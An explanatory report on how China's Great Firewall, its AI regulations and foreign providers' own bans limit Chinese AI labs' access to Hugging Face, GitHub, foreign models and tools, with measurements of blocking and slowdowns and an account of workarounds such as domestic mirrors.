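# How China's information controls limit its AI labs' access to foreign data, models and tools

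## The foreign inputs an AI lab needs and the controls that stand in the way

China's information controls are the technical systems, laws and licensing rules the state uses to decide what people in the country can read, send and use online. The best known is the Great Firewall, which blocks or disrupts connections to chosen foreign sites at China's network borders. The government built it for political reasons, years before anyone had trained a large language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Newer rules deal with AI directly, limiting what data developers may use to train public AI services, what data and technology may leave the country, and which foreign AI services people may use.

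China's information controls matter to its AI developers because much of the material they work with is on foreign websites. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among the country's frontier labs, which train general-purpose models nearly as capable as the best that exist. Their best models still trail the best American ones by some months, and information controls are one of several possible causes.

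### What a lab takes from abroad

An AI lab builds a language model in stages and uses foreign material at every stage. Researchers choose a design, and engineers write and test the training software. Next comes pre-training, a long run in which computers process a corpus (a very large body of text or other data) and adjust the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) until it predicts the text well. Post-training then uses shorter runs on selected examples to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or writes code. Finally, the lab tests the model and releases it.

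| Input | Where it usually sits | Stage and use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Preprint servers, conference and journal sites | Design, when researchers look for methods that worked elsewhere |
| Code | GitHub, Microsoft's site for hosting software projects | Engineering, when teams adapt published programs for training or data cleaning |
| Software packages | Online package repositories | Engineering; each new machine needs them, including frameworks such as PyTorch that do the mathematics of training |
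| Datasets | The open web; Hugging Face, a New York company's platform for sharing models and data | Pre-training, post-training and testing |
| Model weights | Mostly Hugging Face | Post-training, when a team starts from someone else's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download); testing, for comparison |
| Foreign AI services | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models | Engineering, as coding assistants; post-training, as a source of example answers |
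| Technical discussion | Forums, social media, chat groups, conferences | Every stage, often when something has gone wrong |

A few foreign sites hold many of these inputs. By autumn 2023, Hugging Face had become unreachable from China without special software. That autumn, L-Squared's *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development* reported about 200 search results for Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, on the Chinese code-hosting site Gitee, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face. Gitee is mainly a site for code, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap, but it gives an idea of how uneven the supply was.

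Most of the inputs in the table are files. Somebody has to get a paper, a package or a set of weights across the border only once, and then copies can circulate inside China. Users in China can't copy a foreign AI service such as Claude, because the company that owns the model keeps it on its own servers. They need a working connection and a working account whenever they use it. Discussion can be copied only in part, since people can share an old forum thread but can't use the copy to ask its author a question.

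AI services are a partial exception because their answers can be saved. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), a developer does this at scale by sending the stronger model millions of queries through its API, the interface other programs use to access it, and building a dataset from the replies. The Associated Press (2026) reported that three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in September 2026 of doing this to American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless.

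### Four kinds of Chinese control

Blocking connections is the oldest control. The national firewall blocks thousands of domains, according to the American advocacy group Freedom House, and Henan province has added its own filter. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central regulator of data exports and public generative AI services, also has the main authority over online content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) licenses the carriers that move traffic across the border. The police handle people who bypass the blocks, typically with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere.

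The police may soon have more legal power to restrict access to foreign information. On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law that would write the blocking of foreign information into statute and forbid tools that help people reach it (Human Rights Watch, *China*, 2026). Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, adds that providers of such tools would face fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $72,500), that police could detain offenders for up to 15 days without going to court, and that the draft contains no explicit exemption for corporate VPNs. The draft forbids only the "illegal" production, sale or use of the tools, so state-approved connections would presumably survive, although Nie reads it as a blanket ban. The legislative tracker NPC Observer, in *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of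 China*, lists the law as planned but not enacted. Nie expects it by late 2027.

Restrictions on training data work differently, because they apply to material that a developer may already have. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police and four other central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, and Article 19 requires them to explain their training data to inspectors on request. But Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab can lawfully develop a model that it could not lawfully release to the public there.

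China also limits what may leave the country. Data export rules set conditions for sending personal or important data abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology, but people abroad could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Founders, researchers and executives at private AI start-ups now also need official permission to travel abroad, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

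Rules on what can leave China can also affect a lab's access to foreign inputs, because many of those inputs require something or someone to go out first. A coding assistant on a foreign server can only work on code that the developer has sent there. A researcher who wants to join the informal conversations at a foreign conference has to travel to it.

The last kind of control applies to foreign AI services. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires any service that can sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithms. Article 20 lets the CAC have technical measures taken against foreign services that do not comply. Resellers are an easier target than foreign companies. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that in 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch summoned a small studio that ran more than ten websites and ordered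 it to stop offering access to ChatGPT.

On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, issued a notice, *AI Transfer Stations*, about relay services, which resell access to AI models, including foreign ones not offered in China. The ministry warned of leaks and resale of data, and said customers use relays to get around limits on "network access, official authorization, and cross-border transmission". It advised developers to choose authorised platforms, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported, but did not announce a ban.

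### Barriers from outside China

In that notice, the "official authorization" that relay customers lack is probably that of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the ministry uses "official" elsewhere in the text for the model makers' own services and list prices. Neither company supports users in mainland China. These are provider-side bans, meaning a foreign company's own refusal to serve users in China or Chinese-owned firms, so Beijing cannot lift them.

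Commentary often confuses the two. Three accounts of the relay market from autumn 2026 describe the barrier its customers avoid in three different ways. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) refers to region bans in its title. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) refers to "U.S. AI export controls", which suggests a government rule. *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) describes Claude as "officially blocked in the country", which a reader could easily take to mean that the Chinese state blocked it.

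Chinese controls and foreign companies' own restrictions are easy to confuse because they often block the same service. While the CAC was punishing resellers of ChatGPT in 2024, OpenAI was preparing to cut off its API in the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau from 9 July. Either China's controls or OpenAI's cutoff would have been enough to block access on the mainland, but Hong Kong lies outside the Great Firewall, so developers there lost access only because of OpenAI's decision.

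American export controls on advanced AI chips are another outside restriction, this one on computing power. They matter here mainly as a rival explanation to China's information controls, because a lab short of chips will train smaller models, or train them later, even if its staff can browse the internet freely.

If Beijing dropped all its controls tomorrow and nobody else changed anything, a student in China could open Hugging Face at home, but Anthropic would still refuse the student a Claude account, and chips would be as scarce as before. Of these three limits, only the block on Hugging Face results from China's information controls.

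### Porous censorship

The effect of these controls is hard to measure because people can get around most of the blocks. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, whose 2017 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* divided Chinese censorship into fear (the threat of punishment), friction (making information slower or costlier to reach) and flooding (burying it under other material). Censors use fear mostly against journalists, activists and other prominent people. Everyone else faces friction, and Roberts's classic example is the Great Firewall, which leaves information available to anyone willing to spend the time and money to reach it.

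Surveys put VPN use at around 3 to 5% of urban residents, and only half of urban internet users knew that the Firewall existed. Those who knew the Firewall could be bypassed but did not bypass it mostly said that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother. Very few said that they were afraid. The people who did bypass it were younger, richer, better educated and more likely to work for a foreign enterprise, which is why Roberts calls the Firewall a regressive tax. A summary of Roberts's later book, *Censored*, describes the Firewall's porousness as "not a flaw but a feature", since it lets the government keep most people away from foreign information without provoking those who badly want it.

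Sudden blocks are the exception because they can push people to get around the controls. When the government blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, users who were attached to it downloaded what Roberts and a co-author believe were millions of VPNs, and many went on to visit other blocked sites. Programmers who use an AI tool every working day would probably react to losing it more like those Instagram users than like people who have never read a blocked foreign newspaper.

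The mechanism Roberts describes also applies to AI developers, with two adjustments, but the figures do not, because Roberts studied the general public and mostly political information, and developers have much stronger reasons to get around the controls. First, developers may face more risk than expense. Relay services sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to research described in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, and some of them run on stolen credit cards or accounts registered in bulk. Second, some controls are much harder to evade than others. A developer can reach a blocked dataset with a VPN, but a VPN does not help when an inspector asks what went into a public chatbot.

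### Four users

The same set of controls can cost one developer almost nothing and another a career. Four typical users make the differences easier to follow.

A frontier lab can afford nearly any connection. It can lease a licensed line, a lawful cross-border connection from a state-approved carrier, and it may have subsidiaries abroad. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly used overseas entities to get around Anthropic's restrictions (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Money helps less with the other controls. A lab with a public chatbot must satisfy the training rules, and its leading staff now need permission to travel.

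A university group has less money but probably the easiest legal position. L-Squared expected researchers at universities and companies to keep their access to Hugging Face because they can usually use VPNs lawfully. The Interim Measures also do not apply to a group that offers nothing to the public.

A small startup may have to meet the same training rules as a frontier lab, but without the lawyers or the overseas office. It is also the most exposed to decisions by AI companies in San Francisco. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa describes a co-founder of a Beijing startup who suddenly lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, after the company announced identity checks. The co-founder did not know whether the checks were the cause. If they were, the loss resulted from Anthropic's policy rather than the Great Firewall.

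A self-taught student has no employer's international connection to use and may not know what they are missing. Using a VPN also carries personal risk. L-Squared mentions that the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one.

The evidence needs to show both how much harm the controls do and who bears it. If students and startups bear most of it, the frontier labs' release dates might show no effect for years, even as fewer people learn the field and fewer small firms survive to try unusual ideas. Harm to the labs themselves should appear sooner, as slower work or weaker models. State surveillance may offset some of the harm. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) that censorship makes information harder for Chinese researchers to get, while surveillance supplies Chinese firms with large datasets,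 but they left open which effect is bigger. Surveillance data clearly helps with face recognition, but it is much less clear how much it helps a model learn to write code.

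## How the Great Firewall blocks and slows AI platforms

When an engineer in Beijing tries to open huggingface.co, the laptop starts a short exchange of messages with a server abroad, which the Great Firewall can break at several points. The firewall consists mostly of inspection devices near the gateways between Chinese and foreign networks, and lists of the names and addresses they look for. The government publishes neither the design nor the lists, so researchers have learned most of what they know by sending test traffic across the border and recording what comes back.

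### One request from a Beijing laptop

The laptop first has to turn the site's name into a numerical address, because networks route traffic by number. It sends a query to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, usually through a nearby server called a resolver. The query is normally unencrypted, so a device along the route can read the site's name.

According to Batke and Edelson's *Censorship*, most of the firewall's devices receive a copy of the traffic through a second cable, which is cheaper than filtering everything on the main cable in real time. Because they get only a copy, these devices can't stop a laptop's query for a site's address, so they send back a forged answer with a wrong address. They are much closer to the laptop than a directory server overseas, so the forgery nearly always arrives first, and the laptop ignores the real answer.

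*Mind the IP Gap* (2025) dates China's first documented forged DNS answers to 2002. Forged answers spread because resolvers save recent answers and reuse them for later requests. A 2014 study cited by Batke and Edelson tested about 150,000 resolvers in China and got false answers from more than 99.85% of them. The forged answers usually lead to unrelated addresses, often ones that belong to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox, so the user sees an error instead of the government block page that some countries show.

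An engineer who knows the correct address can skip the directory by writing the address into a settings file on the laptop. To block these connections, the firewall also keeps a separate list of addresses. Border gateways normally supply Chinese networks with routes abroad, but they mark listed addresses as unreachable, so the router discards the laptop's messages. Many small sites share an address, so blocking one can block the others too.

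If the address is correct and not on the list, the laptop and the foreign server open a connection and agree on a key to encrypt it. Encryption hides the pages the engineer reads, but the laptop's opening message usually still shows the site's name in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which a server that hosts several sites needs to pick the right one. By 2019 the firewall had devices that read this field. When a device finds a listed name, it sends the laptop and the server forged resets, the standard signal for closing a connection. Each reset appears to come from the other end, so both close the connection.

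Hoang and Feamster (2024) found in *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* that after a computer requested certain domain names, the firewall discarded all further traffic from that computer to the same server for up to 350 seconds. An engineer who reloads the page a minute later may get no response, and could easily conclude that the site is down.

Hoang and Feamster's evidence comes from GFWeb, which sends messages naming a domain from machines on one side of the firewall to machines they control on the other, then watches for forged resets. Between February 2022 and September 2023 it tested 1.02 billion domains. In an average month it found about 528,000 entries on the list for unencrypted web traffic but only 24,000 on the list for encrypted traffic, which takes more computing resources to inspect. An earlier system built by the same group found about 247,000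 entries a month on the DNS list. The lists only partly overlap, so a site can pass one check and fail another, and a study that tests only one can report a blocked site as open.

The firewall has also adapted to newer kinds of encryption. One early scheme hid the site name, and by mid-2020 the firewall was dropping every connection that used it. QUIC, a faster protocol for web connections, encrypts its opening message, but an observer can decrypt it. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues found in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* that the firewall has been decrypting these messages at scale since 7 April 2024 and blocking the ones that name listed sites. This blocking works poorly when traffic is heavy. According to Batke and Edelson, it stops around half or more of the banned QUIC connections in the middle of the night but misses the vast majority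 during the day.

The firewall sometimes blocks far more than usual. For about 74 minutes after midnight on 20 August 2025, it sent forged resets to every connection on port 443, which encrypted websites normally use (Wu 2025, *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*). Other common ports kept working, including port 22, so an engineer who had set up GitHub access through that port could have kept downloading code while every foreign website on port 443 failed to open.

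Blocking also varies by location. Henan province has its own filter, which inspects traffic leaving the province, so a student in Zhengzhou, its capital, faces both a provincial and a national blocklist. Between November 2023 and March 2025, with a gap of several months in the measurements, *A Wall Behind A Wall* counted 4.2 million domains that the Henan filter had blocked at some point, more than five times the national firewall's total. The provincial list also changed more often. A report that a site works in Beijing is therefore weak evidence that it works in Henan.

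### Slow connections to sites that are not blocked

A site that the firewall doesn't block can still be frustratingly slow. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a rented cloud server in Beijing to download a 50-megabyte file every hour in the first week of April 2025. The file came from Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web content from servers around the world. The median speed over a direct connection was 64.24 megabits per second (Mbps), but it fell to 7.32 Mbps in the slowest hour of the day. Servers in Shanghai and Guangzhou gave nearly the same results.

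Those speeds are fine for reading papers. They are a problem for someone downloading model weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, and a terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time:

| Speed | Where the figure comes from | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | A fast data-centre link | 13 minutes |
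| 64.24 Mbps | Habib and colleagues, median | 35 hours |
| 10 Mbps | A slow connection, for comparison | 9 days |
| 7.32 Mbps | Habib and colleagues, slowest hour | 12.6 days |

For the server in Beijing, 35 hours is a better estimate than 12.6 days, because a real download would run through both fast and slow hours. The test used only one small file and one foreign company. Download tools that open many connections at once may be faster, and a student's home connection may be slower. At the estimated speed, a lab that needs one set of weights can download it over a weekend. A team that wants to compare ten models of that size, or that has to replace a corrupted file, would wait longer.

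In the fullest study of the slowness, *Characterizing Transnational Internet Performance and the Great Bottleneck of China* (2020), Zhu, Man and colleagues measured downloads between 29 countries and regions in 2019. They found that only mainland China and five African countries had unstable connections with the rest of the world. They then tested connections between 18 locations in mainland China and 17 outside it for 53 days. Roughly 70% of the pairs spent at least five hours a day in what they called a slowdown, with speeds mostly below 1 Mbps. At 1 Mbps, a terabyte takes about three months to download. They capped their main tests at 4 Mbps to avoid wasting bandwidth, so the results show how often connections were slow but not how fast the good ones could be.

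The slowdowns followed a daily pattern. On a connection from Virginia to Beijing, speeds dropped shortly after 8 a.m. Beijing time, stayed below half a megabit per second for most of the day and recovered between 1 and 2 a.m. GitHub was among the unblocked sites affected. Apple, Microsoft and Bing were mostly unaffected because their servers for Chinese users were inside the country.

Nearly all the losses were on traffic entering China, which is a problem for AI developers because they mostly download papers, packages and weights. Uploading a finished model to a foreign site would have been much easier, since outgoing data was almost unaffected.

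Zhu and colleagues found several pieces of evidence that the firewall's inspection may not be the cause of the slowdown. Devices that work from copies of the traffic can't delay the originals. Encrypted, unencrypted and VPN traffic were all affected about equally, as they would be by ordinary congestion. In 71% of cases the bottleneck was further inside China than the first router across the border. In a separate one-day test, the bottleneck coincided with a device sending forged resets only about a third of the time.

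The firewall may still be partly responsible for the slowdowns. Speeds fell and recovered more sharply than normal congestion would suggest, and Zhu and colleagues could detect only devices that inject resets, so they may have missed equipment that discards traffic directly. Batke and Edelson describe such equipment, though their examples target particular kinds of traffic, such as connections to circumvention sites.

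The other possible explanation for poor cross-border connections is commercial. Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, held 98.5% of the country's cross-border capacity, and all three sold premium international connections to businesses. A carrier can more easily sell a premium service when its basic one is poor. In a one-day test, China Telecom's best tier lost about 3% of messages on average, compared with 5% on the cheapest tiers. A connection through a large Hong Kong carrier lost 1% or less.

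Congestion on underbuilt networks seems the most likely direct cause of the slowdown. Whether this counts as an information control depends on why the networks stayed underbuilt. Because the state owns the carriers, outsiders could not tell a commercial decision from a political one.

### The Hugging Face block

Hugging Face was trying to win over Chinese users when its access problems in China began. It had opened an account on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, in November 2022 and launched a volunteer-run Chinese blog in April 2023. It had also appointed a China lead, who spoke at a government-sponsored AI conference in Shanghai that July.

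The Great Firewall started blocking huggingface.co on 7 May 2023, according to Chiu (2024), writing for the news site Rest of World with early access to GFWeb's data. The next day, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported being unable to open Hugging Face. Service resumed shortly afterwards, according to L-Squared, and at the time the block could have passed for an ordinary outage.

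The two dates are close enough that they could refer to the same event, but Chiu treats 7 May as the start of the block, while L-Squared describes a short interruption and then a lasting one from September. The authorities may have lifted the first block and later imposed another. The firewall also has separate lists for separate kinds of traffic, so the name may instead have gone onto one list in May and others later, but neither account shows which happened.

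By 12 September at the latest, Hugging Face was inaccessible again, and this time access did not return. A Beijing language-software engineer posting on Zhihu as Johnson7788 began writing near-daily updates about trying to restore access. After a week of network tests and correspondence with the company, Johnson concluded on 19 September that the block came from inside China, and blamed the CAC.

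Johnson then phoned and emailed one government body after another, and each passed the matter on. In an email on 30 September, Johnson complained to the centre that handles cybersecurity emergencies that training models had become almost impossible. When Johnson asked the chatbot on the government's national services website which department was responsible, it replied that the question was too profound. The updates stopped on 8 October. Johnson's answer had about 1,000 upvotes when it too was blocked in the middle of the month.

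On 20 October, a Hugging Face spokesperson said "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now" (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*). The company did not say which regulations it meant.

The authorities gave no public reason, but there are three main explanations. L-Squared thought the most likely was the Interim Measures on generative AI, which had come into force on 15 August. Hugging Face offered demonstrations of models that had not undergone the security assessments those rules require of public services. A doctoral student on Zhihu made the same argument and thought the site should have been disciplined sooner. The timing fits the September block well, but the rules were still only a draft at the time of the May block.

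A broader worry about foreign tools that generate content is consistent with both dates. Chiu found that most of the blocked AI sites in GFWeb's data either seemed to use ChatGPT's technology or helped people edit images and video. The firewall had blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023 and dozens of similar services that month. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Chiu interviewed, thought the government was mainly concerned about content-generation platforms outside its control, which people could use to mock its leaders.

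The third possibility is industrial policy. L-Squared suggested that officials may also have wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms, a goal that Article 6 of the Interim Measures supports. This would better explain why officials tolerated the damage than why they acted in May. Alibaba's ModelScope was already a domestic alternative, but Zhihu users complained that the Chinese substitutes weren't good enough.

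Of the three, concern about content seems the best supported, though the order in which the domains were blocked may count against it. Hugging Face runs many of its interactive demonstrations, called Spaces, on a separate domain, hf.space. If the demonstrations were the problem, the censors should have blocked that domain first. Yet according to a reply in *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, hf.space worked for a long time after the main site was blocked and had only recently become unreachable on many networks. The reply relies on user reports and admits that there is no formal measurement. If the reply is right, the censors either had another concern in 2023 or listed the best-known domain and overlooked the other.

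China probably still blocks Hugging Face's main site, but the best evidence is more than two years old. In March and April 2024, Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, queried almost 125,000 DNS resolvers in China for huggingface.co and got wrong answers 98% of the time. In June 2026, Voidly (2026), a monitoring site that seems to have ties to a VPN seller, still listed Hugging Face as blocked in China.

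That listing may rest on very little evidence. In April, Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) found fewer than ten relevant events per domain for Hugging Face and several other services in the records of OONI, which collects censorship tests from volunteers. By 30 November 2026, Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* gave no verdict because the site had paused its checks while it reviewed the source. None of this suggests that the government has lifted the block.

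### Why GitHub stayed open

The government also blocked GitHub a decade earlier, but backed down within days. On 21 January 2013 Chinese users began getting forged DNS answers for the site, reportedly because of political material posted there. Programmers protested on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wrote that the block was unjustifiable and would cut China's programmers off from the world, and users shared his post more than 80,000 times. GitHub was working again by 23 January.

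GitHub encrypts all its pages, so the firewall can detect that someone is visiting github.com but not which page they are reading. The authorities therefore couldn't block one political document without blocking all the code as well. Three days after the block ended, someone tried another method, sending users in China a fake security certificate that could have let an attacker read their traffic. Browsers flagged the certificate as invalid, and the attempt was soon noticed.

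In March 2015 attackers flooded GitHub with traffic aimed at two projects that helped people get round Chinese censorship. Researchers traced the attack to a system alongside the Great Firewall. The system had hijacked the browsers of people outside China. GitHub believed the aim was to make it remove content. It now has a formal process for government takedown requests and can hide a page in one country only, so Beijing can ask it to hide a page in China instead of blocking the whole site.

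Since then GitHub has been unreliable rather than blocked. Fake certificates appeared again in March 2020. In October 2023, during the Hugging Face affair, the site was briefly unreachable without a VPN, but it was back by 18 October. As of 2024 there was no blanket block, but access could be slow, and some internet providers restricted raw.githubusercontent.com, the address from which GitHub serves individual files. A programmer may therefore be able to read a project's page but not install the software, because the installation script fetches a file from the restricted address.

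Hugging Face is encrypted like GitHub, and blocking it also hurts Chinese developers, but only GitHub recovered, probably because its block affected more people. In 2013 nearly every software company in China had programmers who used GitHub, and a famous executive spoke up for them. Far fewer people used Hugging Face every day in 2023, many of them had lawful VPNs through an employer or university, and the best-known protester was an engineer using a pseudonym. The political climate was also harsher by then. A platform's usefulness to Chinese industry seems to protect it only when enough influential people notice the block.

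### Which AI sites can people reach?

Blocking across the wider AI industry looks haphazard. Berger and Shavitt tested 61 AI-related domains and concluded that China was probably blocking 14 of them. Nearly all the answers to queries for nine of these domains were wrong. Most queries for the other five timed out, which they attributed to their own equipment, but most of the answers that did arrive were also wrong. They found no blocking in Hong Kong or Macau.

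The firewall blocked some AI services but not similar ones. It blocked the image generators Civitai, DreamStudio, OpenArt and Starryai, but not Midjourney, which is probably the best known. It also blocked Poe and the LMSYS chatbot-comparison site, which both let people try several models in one place, but not a similar service from Vercel. The study found forged answers for ChatGPT's address but correct ones for openai.com, its maker's main site.

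Part of this unevenness comes from the method, because Berger and Shavitt tested only DNS. Resolvers gave the correct address for Google's chatbot Bard, so they concluded that China did not censor it. That is very probably wrong, because the firewall has blocked most Google services since 2014, and a connection can still fail after a resolver gives the correct address. In April 2026, Voidly (2026) found ChatGPT and Gemini (formerly Bard) blocked in every probe it counted, although there were only 12 to 14.

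The rest of the pattern probably reflects how sites get onto the blocklists. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law whom Chiu interviewed, expected the best-known sites with the most traffic to be blocked first, and others to follow in batches as officials discovered them. In spring 2024, for example, the firewall blocked hundreds of religion-related AI sites, including Biblechat.ai, while new services of that kind were multiplying. If so, officials may approve of an unblocked site or may not have dealt with it yet, and developers can't tell which.

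The long-standing blocks on Google and Wikipedia affect AI developers too. The block on Google covers Google Scholar, which researchers use to find papers, and Colab, which lets students run small AI experiments on Google's computers without owning a suitable chip. The firewall has also blocked Wikipedia in every language since 2019, though copies of its text can circulate as files inside China.

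The evidence is weakest for four sites that AI developers use constantly: arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research; PyPI, the standard repository for Python packages; Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software environments; and Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and competitions. None was among the 61 domains that Berger and Shavitt tested or the 14 popular sites in Zhu and colleagues' study. In Chinese developers' experience up to about 2024, arXiv and PyPI opened without a VPN, though often slowly. Kaggle also opened, but new users could get stuck at sign-up because it relied on a Google check that did not load. Docker Hub had become unreachable for many. These are impressions rather than measurements, and access to any of the sites could have changed by late 2026.

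| Site | Does it open in mainland China without a VPN? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Almost certainly not | Berger and Shavitt, spring 2024; thin evidence from 2026 |
| Hugging Face Spaces (hf.space) | Probably not | Undated user reports |
| GitHub | Usually, with slow periods and failures | Zhu and colleagues on speed, 2019; user reports to 2024 |
| ChatGPT | No | Chiu, 2024; Voidly, April 2026 |
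| Gemini | No | Voidly, April 2026 |
| Claude | The website probably does, but Anthropic's own ban still applies | Correct DNS answers in 2024; not among the blocked chatbots Voidly listed in June 2026 |
| Google Search and Scholar | No | Long-standing block |
| Wikipedia | No | Long-standing block |
| arXiv and PyPI | Probably, often slowly | Developers' experience to about 2024 |
| Kaggle | Probably, but sign-up may fail | Developers' experience to about 2024 |
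| Docker Hub | Probably not | Developers' experience to about 2024 |

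## Mirrors, VPNs, licensed lines and overseas offices

Developers in China who can't open Hugging Face or another blocked site can download from a copy inside the country, look for the same files on a Chinese platform, pay for a connection that gets past the firewall, or ask a colleague abroad to fetch the material. Many probably combine two or more of these methods, because none gives access to everything.

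### Mirrors of Hugging Face

The cheapest workaround is a mirror, a copy of a foreign site's files at an address that people in China can reach. The best-known mirror for AI models is hf-mirror.com, a free service set up by a programmer who goes by padeoe.

Most AI programs fetch models with a software library that Hugging Face publishes. The library builds each file's address by adding the names of the model and the file to a base address, normally huggingface.co. HF-Mirror's instructions give a one-line command that changes the base address to hf-mirror.com through a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. The program then sends the mirror every request it would have sent to Hugging Face. The rest of the program usually needs no changes, though some datasets come with their own download scripts, which the user has to edit.

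Some developers have built the workaround into their software, so users may never notice the block. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* describes a language-model toolkit that downloads from hf-mirror unless the user chooses another source. Uni-Mol's *Weights* describes a chemistry package that tries Hugging Face first and switches to the mirror if that fails. Xinference, a program for running models, downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope platform if the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to its *Download Sources*.

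Restricted models are harder to get through the mirror. Some model owners make each user log in to Hugging Face and apply for permission, as Meta did with Llama 2. The mirror does not support logins; its operators say this is to keep accounts safe. Users therefore have to get past the firewall at least once to apply on the official site and collect an access token (a long code that works like a password), which they then give to the download tool. The tool sends the token to the mirror, so users have to trust the mirror's operators with it. A content-delivery service runs a second mirror with the same limitation, according to Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站*.

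Uploads have been less reliable than downloads. In *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录* (a record of fixes for bugs in Hugging Face's library), padeoe described two faults, apparently in early 2024. Hugging Face's command-line upload tool failed when pointed at the mirror, although the same upload worked from a short Python program. Newer versions of the library also failed to load datasets with one-word names, such as GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Users had to go back to older versions until Hugging Face corrected its code.

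The future of the HF_ENDPOINT setting worried padeoe more. Hugging Face had stopped promoting it after closing an experimental product, and padeoe guessed that new programmers would overlook the setting and gradually break it. The mirror therefore relies on an American company to keep supporting an option that most of the company's other users probably never use.

Mirrors often lag behind the original site, but hf-mirror probably has little delay. Files uploaded through it end up in the user's Hugging Face account, so it must pass at least some requests on to the real site. The loss of discussion is a more serious problem, because users who can't log in can't post on the model pages where people report faults and ask the developers questions.

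Mirrors cost money to run, and hf-mirror is funded partly by donations. If a thousand people download a one-terabyte model, the mirror has to send out a petabyte of data. The developers of pyVideoTrans, a video-translation program that uses hf-mirror by default, warned users that the mirror had become increasingly unstable. Downloads often failed or timed out, and the mirror had started refusing requests from users who sent too many. The developers recommended that anyone with a VPN or similar service use it to reach the official site instead.

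Mirrors also carry a security risk. Some older model files can run hidden code when opened. The newer safetensors format removes most of that danger, but it doesn't show whether someone has altered the model's weights. Users can check by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one on Hugging Face, but that requires getting past the firewall.

The legal status of hf-mirror is unclear. The Interim Measures do not forbid hosting copies of model files, but a mirror of a blocked site weakens the block, and the authorities could probably shut it down easily. It was still running in June 2025, nearly two years after Hugging Face became unreachable. Officials may see it as a useful compromise because it gives engineers the files without opening the whole site to the public, or they may not have got round to dealing with it.

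### Package mirrors and the loss of Docker Hub

Chinese universities were running mirrors of foreign software long before the Hugging Face block. A university server regularly copies a whole repository, such as PyPI, and programmers set their installation tool to download from the university's address. A PyPI mirror is nearly complete and needs no login, so it gives programmers almost everything they want from the original, and it is usually faster.

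These services have few resources. A student association called TUNA runs Tsinghua University's mirror, according to a maintenance notice (Zheng 2023, *镜像站维护通知*). The university's computing centre helped to found the mirror, and Megvii, a Chinese AI company best known for face recognition, paid for the storage server. At Huazhong University of Science and Technology, users noticed corrupted files around September 2026. Liu told them in *Mirror Site Disk Recovery* that the maintainers had found two failed drives in the same storage array. A startup that installs its software from such a mirror depends on students and volunteers to notice disk failures.

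Official tolerance can also end suddenly, as it did with Docker Hub. Docker packages a program with the software it needs, so that the program runs the same way on any machine. Developers call these packages container images, and Docker Hub is the main place to find them. AI teams use images to set up many computers at once, or to rerun somebody else's experiment without taking days to install everything.

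In early June 2024, most of the large Docker Hub mirrors in China, including those of big cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, closed or restricted their service within days. The mirror team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University told users that it had stopped copying Docker Hub after a notice from above. The title of SJTUG's *由监管要求下架 dockerhub 镜像* attributes the removal to regulatory requirements. The team did not name the regulator or give a reason.

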